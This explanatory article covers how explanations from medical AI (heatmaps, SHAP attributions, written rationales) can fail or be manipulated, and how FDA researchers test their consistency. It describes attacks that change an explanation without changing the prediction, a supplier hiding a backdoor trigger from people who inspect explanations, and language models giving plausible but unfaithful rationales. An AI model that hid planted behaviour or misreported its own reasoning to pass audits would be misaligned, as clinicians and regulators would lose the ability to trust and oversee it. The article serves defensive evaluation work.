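# Securing the Explanations That Medical AI Gives: Consistency Checks, Adversarial Testing and Monitoring

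## What an explanation pipeline is and how it can fail

Medical AI systems take patient data, such as an X-ray or a set of blood tests, and return a diagnosis, a risk score or a flag for urgent review. Most of the newer systems are neural networks with millions of learned parameters, and nobody can tell from these parameters why a system gave a particular result. Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that tries to supply a reason, using methods that give people something to inspect alongside the result.

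*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review written for radiologists, describes models that detected pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) by relying on the chest drain doctors insert to treat it. Such a model does well in testing but fails on patients who don't have a drain yet, who are the ones who need the diagnosis. An explanation that marks the drain would reveal this fault.

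Explanations mostly take one of three forms. A heatmap is a coloured overlay on a scan that marks the pixels that mattered most to the result. A feature attribution assigns a number to each item in the patient's record, such as +4 points of risk for age and −1 for normal blood pressure, usually shown as a ranked bar chart. A written rationale is a language model's stated reason for its answer.

Software produces all three, and they can be wrong even when the result is right. The explanation pipeline is everything between the patient's data and the explanation on the clinician's screen.

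### From the scanner to the screen

Suppose a woman with a cough and a fever has a chest X-ray. The detector records a raw image, and the machine's software adjusts the contrast and writes a file. A person in the room can already affect the explanation by leaving an object or a printed marker in the field of view. The manufacturer can also affect it, without ill intent, through a software update that changes how all later images look.

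The file goes to the hospital's image archive, the PACS (picture archiving and communication system). Anyone who can write to the archive, such as an administrator, a maintenance contractor or an intruder with a stolen password, could replace the file or change some of its pixels.

In the next step, preprocessing, a script shrinks the image, often from more than 2,000 pixels on a side to 224, and rescales its brightness. Anyone who edits this script changes every image that reaches the model but not the archived originals, so a radiologist who checks an original will see nothing wrong.

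The model is a file of learned weights. Hospitals tend to buy it from a vendor, who may have built it on a public network that somebody else trained. The people who collected the training data, the people who trained that network and the vendor's engineers could all have changed how the model behaves.

The explanation method is a separate program that takes the model and the image and returns one number per pixel or region. Changing its settings, such as which layer of the network to use, gives a different map from the same model. Rendering then turns the numbers into colours, and this step can mislead. Many programs stretch each map to fill the full colour range, so a map of almost-zero values looks as red as a map of large ones. A threshold can hide a faint second hotspot. The system then stores the overlay and displays it on the screen. During these steps, an insider could swap the overlay,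 or an ordinary bug could leave last month's overlay beside a result from this month's model.

A risk model that uses the patient's record has the same stages. A program extracts age, diagnoses and laboratory values from the record, converts units and fills gaps with typical values. Anyone who enters data in the record can change the input, and the programmer who chose the typical values changes it for every patient with a missing test. The explanation method then compares the patient with a set of reference patients that someone has chosen. The display may show only the five largest attributions, which can hide a feature the vendor would rather not discuss if it ranks sixth.

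### The arithmetic behind the explanation

The simplest heatmap is the plain gradient map. Write $f(x)$ for the model's score for a diagnosis, given an image $x$ with pixels $x_1, \dots, x_d$. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, write the map as

$$g(f,x) = \nabla_x f(x) = \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_d}\right).$$

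Each entry in the gradient is the rate at which the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter, and software usually displays its absolute value. This measures how sensitive the score is to the pixel, which differs from how much the pixel contributed to the score. If the score has levelled off near its maximum, the gradient at a pixel may be close to zero even though the pixel helped raise the score to that level.

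Grad-CAM, the most common method in radiology, works with coarser material. A convolutional network, the usual kind for images, passes the picture through layers of filters, and each filter in the last such layer produces a small grid of activations that records where in the image the filter responded. Call the grid of filter $k$ $A^k$, with value $A^k_{ij}$ in cell $(i,j)$, and let $y^c$ be the score for diagnosis $c$. Grad-CAM first gives each filter a weight, the average gradient of the score over the $Z$ cells of the grid:

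$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

It then adds up the grids with those weights and sets negative totals to zero:

$$L^c_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

If two filters have weights 0.5 and −0.2, a cell with activations 4 and 1 scores 2.0 − 0.2 = 1.8 and appears in a warm color, while a cell with activations 0 and 3 scores −0.6 and stays blank. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the grid is typically 7 by 7, so the smooth heatmap on the screen is an enlargement of 49 numbers. On an X-ray 2,500 pixels wide, each number covers a patch about 350 pixels wide.

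For patient records the usual tool is SHAP, a family of methods that estimate the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players. Here the players are the features. Let $N$ be the set of all $d$ features and let $v(S)$ be the model's output when it has only the features in $S$. The attribution of feature $i$, in the notation of Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, is

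$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The term in brackets is the change from adding feature $i$ to a group that lacks it. The fraction is the probability that exactly this group comes before $i$ when the features are added in random order. The Shapley value is therefore the average change from adding feature $i$ across all possible orders.

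A made-up model predicts a patient's risk of readmission from two features, age and creatinine (a blood marker of kidney function). For one patient, it returns the average risk of 10% with neither feature, 20% with age alone, 30% with creatinine alone, and 60% with both. Age adds 20 − 10 = 10 percentage points if it is included first and 60 − 30 = 30 if it is included second, so its attribution is the average, 20 points. Creatinine adds 30 − 10 = 20 points if first and 60 − 20 = 40 if second, so its attribution is 30 points. The two attributions sum to 50 points, the difference between this patient's 60% risk and the 10% average.

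To compute $v(S)$, the software has to fill in a value for each absent feature, usually from reference patients, because a model built for two features cannot run on one. Sarpong and Commey show how much the choice of reference matters with the model $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1). Measured against the reference (0, 0), the two features share the credit equally, but against (1, 0), the second feature gets all of it. Both results are correct for the same model and prediction because each explains the prediction relative to a different reference, but a bar chart on a hospital screen is rarely labeled with the reference used. Exact calculation also needs $2^d$ evaluations of $v$ for $d$ features, which Sarpong and Commey call generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, so working systems often estimate each feature's credit by running the model on a sample of partly replaced records.

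A language model generates a written rationale the same way it generates the answer, word by word. No formula or separate program computes the rationale from the model's internal workings.

### Consistency, fidelity and plausibility

An explanation can be good in three senses, and a great deal of confusion comes from running them together.

Consistency is how little the explanation changes when the input changes in ways that should not matter, for example when a technician takes the same X-ray twice. Sarpong and Commey list a strict mathematical version, in which some fixed number $L$ must satisfy $\|\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\| \le L\,\|x_1-x_2\|$ for any two inputs, so a small change in the input can never produce a large change in the explanation. They note that plain gradient maps fail this condition in practice. Fidelity, which many papers call faithfulness, is how well the explanation reflects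 what the model computes. Plausibility is how well the explanation matches what a clinician would point to.

Each can occur without the other two. A program that traces the edges in an X-ray and presents the tracing as a heatmap, for example, would have only consistency. It would outline the ribs and collarbones every time, whatever the model does and wherever the disease is. Some real methods have come close to this. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* recounts an experiment in which Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the learned parameters of networks step by step, and several popular methods kept producing much the same heatmaps.

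An explanation can be faithful to the model without being plausible or stable. For example, a model may have learned to use the lettered marker in the corner of the film. Its plain gradient map is the model's exact derivative at that image, so the map is faithful in that local sense. But the map shows a scatter of specks around a letter, which no radiologist would accept, and a trace of noise in the image can rearrange the specks.

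A written rationale can be plausible without reflecting what produced the answer. For example, a language model answers "pneumonia" and cites a shadow in the right lower lung. The radiologist agrees that the shadow is there, but the answer depended on the word "fever" in the referral note, and a second run produces the same answer with a different reason.

A clinician can judge only the plausibility of an explanation from the screen. Checking fidelity requires access to the model, and checking consistency requires repeated runs. Plausible but unfaithful explanations are therefore especially troublesome, because a clinician can't tell them from good ones by looking.

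Heatmaps often lack plausibility too. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists judged heatmaps from a model that diagnoses a muscle disease. They complained that the highlights were "very broad and generic" or in the wrong place, and five said they fully distrusted the model. The review for radiologists cites a mammography test in which only 41% of Grad-CAM maps had their hottest point inside the lesion that experts had outlined, and two related methods did worse. Of the 179 radiology studies from 2016 to January 2021 that offered explanations with their deep-learning models, the same review reports that just one used a formal measure of the explanations' quality.

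### Accident, poor method or attack

Suppose the heatmap for the woman with the cough highlights her left shoulder. One possible cause is ordinary variation in the data. She may have stood at an angle, or the hospital may have switched to a portable machine whose images differ from those in the training set. In either case, the pipeline is working as designed on an input its designers did not foresee, and the diagnosis may well be less reliable too.

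The method may also be poor. In that case the explanation is bad on perfectly normal inputs, and changing the method changes the story. Krishna and colleagues, as Sarpong and Commey report, compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. (Identical rankings would score 1, unrelated ones 0.)

Or somebody did it on purpose. The basic tool is the prediction-preserving perturbation, a small change to the input that leaves the model's result the same but may change the explanation. In the notation above, the attacker looks for an image $x'$ close to $x$ such that

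$$f(x') \approx f(x) \quad\text{but}\quad g(f,x') \neq g(f,x).$$

Ghorbani and colleagues, whom Baniecki and Biecek credit with the first such attack, found $x'$ in small steps. At each step, they computed which direction to move each pixel to change the explanation most, then moved every pixel slightly in that direction. They kept the total change to any pixel within a fixed limit and the predicted class unchanged.

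The three causes can look identical on the screen, but different tests help tell them apart. Running the pipeline again on an untouched copy from the detector exposes an altered file, and a second explanation method may expose a weakness in the first. A heatmap that stays stable under random noise is not necessarily safe from attack. Random noise changes the 50,176 pixels of a 224 by 224 image in directions that mostly cancel out, while an attacker chooses the direction for each pixel so that their effects add up. The causes are also linked, since an attack of this kind succeeds by exploiting a method or a model that was already unstable.

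*Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, a doctoral dissertation by Noppel (2026), sorts threats by what the attacker alters: the input, the training data, the model or the surrounding system. A hospital may find it more useful to start with the people involved.

| Adversary | Access | What they can alter | Likely aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider who alters inputs | Files on their way to the model, through a stolen password or a compromised device | Pixels of a scan, entries in a record | Make a false finding look well supported, or discredit a correct one |
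| Insider | A legitimate account at the hospital or the company that runs the system | Archive, preprocessing, settings, stored explanations, display | Cover up an error after the event, or justify a decision already taken |
| Supplier of a tampered model | Training data or model weights, before the hospital receives them | The model itself, including a hidden trigger (a pattern that switches its behaviour) | Keep a planted behaviour out of sight of anyone who inspects the explanations |
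| Vendor with something to hide | The whole product | Model, explanation method, reference patients, rendering | Pass an audit with a model that uses information it should not use |

The vendor is the hardest of the four to guard against because it does not need to break into anything. Choosing reference patients is part of designing the explanation, so it would be difficult to prove that a vendor chose the ones that give the most harmless-looking bar chart in order to deceive.

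The case for defending clinical explanations against such attacks rests on experiments, not on recorded harm to patients. Baniecki and Biecek's survey covers more than 50 papers, and the ten common types of attack it lists all come from research publications, with no hospital incidents among them. It is unclear how reassuring this is. A successfully forged explanation leaves the diagnosis unchanged, so the people who use that diagnosis have no obvious reason to look for a forgery.

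### What clinicians see, and what they do with it

Products on the market explain less than the research literature might suggest. Between January 2016 and October 2023, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared 104 distinct AI products that help clinicians detect, diagnose or prioritise findings in medical images. Of these, 59% were triage tools, which move suspicious scans up the queue without marking the image. This is the main reason "no explanation" was the most common category. Products that did give an explanation nearly always showed a location, as a box or a heatmap. Five products described a finding in words such as "round", five gave measurements and one displayed similar past cases. None offered a counterfactual, an altered image that shows what would have changed the result. These counts are three years old and predate most clinical use of language models.

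The best-known test of whether explanations protect clinicians from a bad model had discouraging results. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published it in *JAMA* in 2023. As The Hospitalist reported, they recruited hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states and randomly assigned 226 to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone. Each clinician read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Two cases came without AI predictions, six with them, and one with advice from an imaginary colleague.

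The researchers deliberately biased some of the models that made the predictions. One of these models, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. The explanations were heatmaps, and those for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, so an attentive reader could have noticed the problem.

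| | Change in accuracy, prediction alone | Change in accuracy, prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to a baseline of 73% without AI. Heatmaps barely reduced the fall, although reducing it was their purpose. This result is easy to misquote. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the 9.1-point fall with explanations in a passage on the counterproductive effects of transparency, but the fall without explanations was larger. The study's main limits, which The Hospitalist also lists, are that it was a web survey rather than clinical work and that its participants were younger than average.

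Later reader studies mostly agree. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) studied 94 radiographers and students who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps and AI diagnoses for X-rays of arms and hands. The model was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. Its feedback improved accuracy in general, but not when the AI was wrong or when students read cases with disease. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) compared eight explanation formats among 33 physicians and medical students. Half of the participants trusted false AI diagnoses across the formats, and heatmaps led to the most wrong answers. Even with the format participants liked best, a box on the image plus a written report, 32% of diagnoses were false. Each format had only one correct and one incorrect case, so the ranking of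 formats is unreliable, but the general level of misplaced trust is harder to dismiss.

Heatmaps may add little even when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap, but the further gain was not statistically significant. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a contrary result, in which three radiologists improved from 96.7% to 99.9% with Grad-CAM heatmaps. But they always read each scan without the heatmap first, and a second look may help by itself.

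AI errors can mislead inexperienced readers more than experienced ones. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. When the AI had falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, down from 19 of 30 without the marks. The most experienced readers' ratings did not change. Yet inexperienced clinicians also gain most from good explanations, according to a 2023 study by Gaube and colleagues that *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) summarises. Restricting explanations to experts would therefore withhold them from the clinicians who benefit most.

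Written support seems to sway people more than a heatmap does, toward both correct and incorrect advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions alone and then with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians who had been wrong adopted correct advice 77% of the time when it came with a supporting citation and 34% of the time when it didn't. Physicians who had been right resisted incorrect advice only 35% of the time when it came with a citation, compared with 92% when it didn't. Answers were grouped by whether they included a citation, so other differences between the questions may explain part of the gap, though it is very large. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a weaker pattern for written explanations. Participants followed correct advice more often than before (74.6%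 against 69.9%) and overrode wrong advice about as often (37.7% against 40.0%).

Nearly all of these experiments pair wrong advice with whatever explanation the system produced. Few test forged explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a suitable design, in which the researchers shuffled the feature attributions beside an insulin dose without telling the physicians, but they tried it on only ten cases.

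So any estimate of the harm from forgery is partly guesswork. If clinicians overlook a heatmap that highlights the wrong part of an X-ray, an attacker gains little in patient care by moving it to the right part. The attacker would gain more by forging citations and written reasons, which clinicians do act on, and more still in an audit, where a developer, hospital committee or regulator relies on the explanations to decide whether the model is fit for use. If clinicians overlook misplaced heatmaps, relying on them to spot bad explanations is also a weak safeguard, and explanations have to be checked earlier in the pipeline.

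## How FDA researchers test whether mammography heatmaps are consistent

A vendor can check the consistency of its heatmaps before any clinician sees them, because the test needs only the model, the explanation method and some images. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test for mammography, and a journal version followed in January 2026. All four authors work at the FDA, so vendors have good reason to read their work, though the article includes a disclaimer that it presents their views and not the agency's policy.

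The consistency test is the first of four stages in evaluating an explanation method. The next stages test plausibility, fidelity and finally usefulness, which means whether the explanation helps a clinician do the task better or faster. The first three stages can use existing images, but testing usefulness requires a study with clinicians. Testing usefulness last saves clinicians' time, because methods that fail earlier are never included in that study. The results go on a scorecard that also lists the explanation method, its software version, the task, the intended users and the known failures.

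### The mammography experiment

The researchers used 150 synthetic mammograms from the M-SYNTH collection, half of which contain one lesion. The exact position of each lesion is known, so the evaluation does not depend on how carefully a radiologist outlined it. Synthetic images also let the researchers compare X-ray doses, which would be unethical with real patients.

The model was a Faster R-CNN, a neural network that draws boxes around objects and gives each box a confidence score. The researchers trained it on images of fatty breasts, with lesions of 7 mm radius. On fatty breasts it reached an AUC of 1, which means every image with a lesion scored higher than every image without one. Its AUC fell as breast density increased. For the test, the researchers shrank the lesions to 5 mm so the model would make some mistakes.

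They explained its output with two methods, Ablation CAM and Eigen CAM. Both build a heatmap from grids of activations, as Grad-CAM does, but they combine the grids differently. Ablation CAM switches off one filter at a time and weights that filter's grid by the fraction of the model's score that is lost. If the score is 0.8 with every filter working, 0.4 without filter A and 0.76 without filter B, then A gets a weight of (0.8 − 0.4)/0.8 = 0.5 and B gets (0.8 − 0.76)/0.8 = 0.05. Eigen CAM displays the pattern that accounts for the most variation in the grids (their first principal component). It doesn't use the model's score, so it can highlight tissue that many filters respond to even if the diagnosis doesn't depend on it.

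The researchers then lowered the radiation dose, which makes images noisier, and rotated the images, by 50 degrees in one published example. The detector's accuracy stayed stable, but the heatmaps changed. The article describes "notable fluctuations" in all three similarity measures but doesn't set a threshold for calling a heatmap inconsistent.

So steady accuracy does not guarantee a steady heatmap. The reason the heatmaps moved is less clear. Accuracy is an average over many images, and a detector could find the same lesions at a low dose by relying on different pixels. A faithful heatmap should then move, and any fault would be in the model. A mammography machine holds the breast between two plates, which allows far less than 50 degrees of rotation, so the dose changes are the better guide to what would happen in a clinic.

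### Measuring how far a heatmap moved

Intersection over union (IoU) compares areas. The software keeps the pixels above some cut-off in each heatmap, which gives two marked areas $A$ and $B$, and divides the area they share by the area they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

If two heatmaps each mark 400 pixels and share 300 of them, together they cover 400 + 400 − 300 = 500 pixels, so the IoU is 300/500 = 0.6. Sliding a 20-by-20-pixel square 5 pixels sideways gives this result, so even a small shift lowers the IoU sharply when the mark is small. The IoU is 0 whether the square slides 20 pixels or moves to the other side of the image.

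Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between the two heatmaps, pixel by pixel. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares their local brightness, contrast and pattern. For two small windows $a$ and $b$ at the same position, with means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{ab}$, it is

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2)},$$

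where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The software averages this over all windows, and identical heatmaps score 1. If the second heatmap is half as strong as the first everywhere, the brightness part and the contrast part each come to about 0.8, and the SSIM is about 0.64. But if the software first stretches both maps to the full colour range, the SSIM is 1 and the loss of strength disappears. It is therefore worth comparing the raw numbers as well as the picture on the screen.

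None of these measures takes account of how much the image changed. Relative input stability (RIS) does. In its usual form, with $g(f,x)$ for the heatmap of model $f$ on image $x$ and $x'$ for a changed copy, it is

$$\mathrm{RIS} = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\| \dfrac{g(f,x)-g(f,x')}{g(f,x)} \right\|_p}{\max\left(\left\| \dfrac{x-x'}{x} \right\|_p,\ \epsilon\right)}.$$

The numerator is the relative change in the heatmap, and the denominator is the relative change in the image. With $p=2$, the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squares over all pixels, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that keeps the denominator above zero. If every value in the heatmap changes by 30% and every pixel in an image of the same size changes by 2%, the RIS is 15. A lower RIS means a more consistent heatmap. Rotation makes the RIS misleadingly low unless the software aligns the images first, because a rotated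 image differs from the original at nearly every edge even though it shows the same breast.

Relative output stability (ROS) has the same numerator, but its denominator is the change in the model's output, $\|f(x)-f(x')\|_p$. A perturbation that preserves the prediction but greatly changes the heatmap therefore gives a very high ROS. ROS has no natural scale, so a vendor cannot reuse a threshold from a system with a different image size. For a heatmap of 224 by 224 pixels, a uniform change of 30% makes the numerator 0.3 × 224 = 67.2. The ROS is then 672 if the output shifts by 0.1 and 6,720 if it shifts by 0.01.

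### A consistency check in five steps

In a routine check, the heatmap of a changed image, once the software has undone the change, should be close to the heatmap of the original. If $T$ is the change, this means

$$T^{-1}\big(g(f,T(x))\big) \approx g(f,x).$$

1. Choose changes that happen in the clinic, at the size they happen there. For mammography these might be a lower dose, a turn of a few degrees or a small shift. The change must leave the diagnosis the same, so a crop that might cut off the lesion is no use.
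2. Run both images through the whole pipeline, and discard the pair if the prediction changed. A heatmap for a different diagnosis should look different. Generate both maps for the same diagnosis, and report how many pairs you discarded.
3. Map the second heatmap back to the original position. Turning a heatmap and turning it back blurs it slightly, so measure that loss on its own first.
4. Compare the two maps with at least one measure based on areas and one based on pixel values. Look at the worst pairs as well as the average.
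5. Compare the result with a threshold taken from repeat scans.

Step 2 can discard many cases. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) applied a strict filter of this kind to 3,354 chest X-rays, keeping only those that three different networks classified correctly at two stages of training. This removed 924 X-rays (27.5%). The filter ensures that a change in the heatmap doesn't merely reflect a corrected classification error, but it also leaves the easier cases. Heatmaps may well be least stable on borderline cases, where clinicians most want help.

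For step 5, Lago and colleagues want developers to define and justify their own threshold for each application, task and type of image. Repeat scans are a sensible basis for the threshold because they show how much heatmaps vary when nothing about the patient has changed. Suppose a clinic has 200 pairs of images, each showing the same breast minutes apart, and 95% of the pairs have an IoU of at least 0.7. If a change of dose takes the IoU below 0.7, it has changed the heatmap more than a repeat exposure usually does. Technologists usually repeat an exposure because the first one was poor, so these pairs vary more than normal and make the threshold lenient. A phantom, a plastic object that imitates breast tissue, avoids this problem and can be exposed any number of times.

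A worse problem is that an unstable explanation method makes this threshold too lenient. Repeat scans will produce very different heatmaps, the threshold will come out at perhaps 0.2, and nearly everything will pass. The clinic therefore also needs a minimum requirement that does not depend on the method, such as both heatmaps having their hottest point in the same lesion. Even a strict threshold covers only the changes that somebody tried, and finding the worst small change takes an adversarial test.

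### The FDA's code

The authors' division at the FDA, the Division of Imaging, Diagnostics and Software Reliability (DIDSR), has also published code for checks of this kind. Its *EXPLICAD* toolkit scores the heatmaps of vision transformers, a newer type of image model that divides a picture into patches and relates each patch to the others. The mammography experiment used a convolutional detector, so EXPLICAD does not simply repeat it. According to DIDSR's *User Guide*, the user loads a model, generates a heatmap for an image and scores the heatmap for plausibility, fidelity and consistency.

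For consistency, EXPLICAD offers SSIM, RIS and ROS. DIDSR's *API Reference* shows that the tool either adds random noise or rotates the image, by default up to 5 degrees in steps of 0.1 degrees, which is a more realistic range than the 50 degrees in the article's example. For RIS, it reports the largest value among the changed copies, so one bad angle is enough to produce a poor score. The documentation has errors, so users should also read the code. The entry for ROS repeats the description of RIS, and the entry for insertion, one of the fidelity tests, reverses the direction of the score.

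The code's introductory page, FDA's *Vision Transformer Explainability Evaluator*, identifies the toolkit as part of the agency's catalogue of regulatory science tools. The FDA's *Regulatory Science Tools Catalog* warns that the agency has not qualified these tools as Medical Device Development Tools, its formal category of accepted methods, and has not evaluated whether they suit any specific use. A vendor that includes EXPLICAD scores in an application would therefore have to argue that the scores are meaningful for its device. It can ask the agency for feedback before applying.

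### A heatmap that never changes

The edge-tracing program described earlier would do well on all of these measures. A program that draws the same blob in the middle of every mammogram would score perfectly, with an IoU and SSIM of 1 and an MSE and RIS of 0 after any change of dose. An evaluator must therefore also make changes that should move the heatmap and check whether it moves.

One such change is to replace the model's weights with random numbers, which destroys what the model has learned, as Adebayo and colleagues did in 2018. The evaluator often does this one layer at a time, working backwards from the output, and computes the heatmap again. If the heatmap looks much the same, it cannot have depended on what the model learned. Elangovan and Ting name Guided Backpropagation, which works as an edge detector, as a method that failed this test.

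Arun and colleagues brought such questions to radiology in 2021. Elangovan and Ting summarise their results as showing that maps from the InceptionV3 network were more useful than those from DenseNet-121. The XRAI method gave the most repeatable maps on InceptionV3 but performed differently on DenseNet-121, and maps from different architectures consistently agreed poorly with each other. A method's good result on one network is therefore weak evidence that it will work well on another.

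Passing the weight randomisation test doesn't prove that a heatmap is useful either. A program that generates a new random map each time would pass, because its map always changes, but it would fail the consistency check. The two tests work best together, since a useful heatmap has to stay stable when the dose changes but change substantially when the model's weights are randomised.

The other approach is to delete the pixels that the heatmap marks and see whether the model's score falls. In the incremental version, the evaluator removes pixels from hottest to coolest and plots the score against the share removed. The area under this curve is the deletion score, and lower is better. Suppose the model's score for a lesion starts at 0.9 and drops to 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 as each quarter of the pixels is removed. The area is 0.25. If the heatmap had ranked the pixels badly, the score might have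 dropped to 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1, which gives an area of about 0.63. An insertion test starts from a blank or neutral image and restores the hottest pixels first, so a higher area is better. The program with the fixed blob would generally do badly on both tests, because most lesions are not in the middle of the image.

Lago and colleagues tried both kinds of test on their detector. Covering the hottest region of the Ablation CAM map lowered the detector's accuracy, but covering the hottest region of the Eigen CAM map had little effect. This is expected, because Eigen CAM ignores the model's score, and it is the article's most useful result for choosing between the two methods. Eigen CAM also did worse on plausibility, because its hottest region matched the lesion's true position less often. Randomising the model's weights was less informative about accuracy, because it ruins accuracy whichever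 heatmap is used.

One of the researchers' illustrations is less convincing. When they removed the hottest region from an image, the heatmap changed a great deal but the detector's prediction stayed the same. They count the large change in the heatmap as a sign of higher fidelity, but the unchanged prediction suggests lower fidelity, because the detector evidently did not need the region the heatmap had marked. The change in the detector's score is safer evidence of fidelity than the change in the heatmap.

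Deletion has its own weakness because the evaluator has to replace the deleted pixels with something. A black square in a breast image is unlike anything in the training data, and the model may react to the square instead of the missing tissue. Using a blurred patch or the image's average grey can give the same heatmap a different score. The authors acknowledge that accuracy can fall after such a change for several reasons, so they treat the link between that fall and the model's reasoning as an assumption.

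### Training a model for consistent heatmaps

A developer who finds inconsistent heatmaps might train the model to produce more consistent ones. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, examined what else such training changes. Using 3,064 brain MRI slices from 233 patients, they trained a network to classify tumours into three types. They then trained the same network again with an added penalty called Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency.

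For each image, the penalty compares the heatmap of a cropped or flipped copy with the original heatmap cropped or flipped in the same way. The penalty is lower when the two match closely and when heatmaps differ between images. The second condition makes the fixed blob a bad solution. The network was never given the tumour outlines that radiologists had drawn.

| Measure | Ordinary training | With the consistency penalty |
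|---|---|---|
| Correct tumour type | 93.63% | 94.87% |
| Heatmaps with their hottest point in the tumour | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Share of the heat that lies in the tumour | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Region removal score (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The heatmaps landed on the tumour more often, but results on the three fidelity tests were mixed. Insertion improved, deletion got worse, and region removal, which deletes whole patches instead of single pixels, did not change. For meningioma, one of the tumour types, the first two results were reversed, with deletion improving from 0.69 to 0.41 and insertion falling from 0.96 to 0.90. The researchers split the patients into five groups and tested on each in turn, and the overall insertion and deletion scores varied between groups by about as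 much as the penalty changed them. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that fidelity changed in either direction. The gain in localisation is larger, although even with the penalty, nearly two-thirds of the heatmaps had their hottest point outside the tumour.

These results come from one network, one explanation method and one random starting point. The images are also biased, since earlier work found that a model can predict the tumour type in this collection from information outside the tumour. This bias may help explain why the network was right about pituitary tumours more than 94% of the time, although fewer than 13% of the heatmaps had their hottest point in the tumour. If a heatmap moves onto the tumour while the network keeps using the background, the heatmap becomes more plausible but less faithful to how the network makes its prediction.

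Akter and colleagues did not measure consistency, even though the training penalty targets it. They show a few flipped images whose heatmaps look more alike than before, but say that this is not a measurement. Some of the crops may also have removed relevant anatomy, since a crop could keep as little as 8% of the image. They recommend separately measuring the property that training targets, the heatmap's overlap with the tumour, and the model's reliance on the marked pixels. These separate measurements are also needed when a vendor advertises heatmaps that fit the tumour better, because that claim concerns only plausibility.

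### When the model changes and the image does not

Vendors retrain their models, and a new version can produce a different heatmap for the same image. Elangovan and Ting studied a case of this using three networks already trained on everyday photographs, DenseNet201, ResNet50V2 and InceptionV3. They trained the networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes, adjusting only the final layer at first and all the layers later. They compared each network's heatmaps after the 8th and 19th passes through the training images. Their IoU figures therefore measure how far the heatmap for an unaltered X-ray moved between two stages of training, not how it responds to noise, rotation or a lower dose.

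The researchers made each comparison with two explanation methods, LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++. LayerCAM gives a filter a separate weight in every cell of its grid, according to the gradient there. Grad-CAM++, like Grad-CAM, gives a filter one weight for the whole grid, but calculates it from higher derivatives. Suppose a filter responds both to a patch of pneumonia and to the edge of a rib, but only the patch affects the score. LayerCAM can suppress the rib, while a method with one weight per filter highlights both.

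All three networks ended with an AUC above 0.99, but which looked most stable depended on the heatmap method. It was InceptionV3 with LayerCAM and DenseNet201 with Grad-CAM++. ResNet50V2 looked least stable with both, scoring 0.519 and 0.383 respectively.

| IoU between the two stages | InceptionV3, LayerCAM | DenseNet201, LayerCAM | InceptionV3, Grad-CAM++ | DenseNet201, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
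| Weighted average | 0.777 | 0.699 | 0.643 | 0.690 |
| Normal | 0.806 | 0.833 | 0.622 | 0.816 |
| Pneumonia | 0.774 | 0.711 | 0.606 | 0.677 |
| Tuberculosis | 0.775 | 0.617 | 0.688 | 0.615 |
| COVID-19 | 0.720 | 0.825 | 0.404 | 0.818 |
| Lung opacity | 0.767 | 0.695 | 0.725 | 0.691 |

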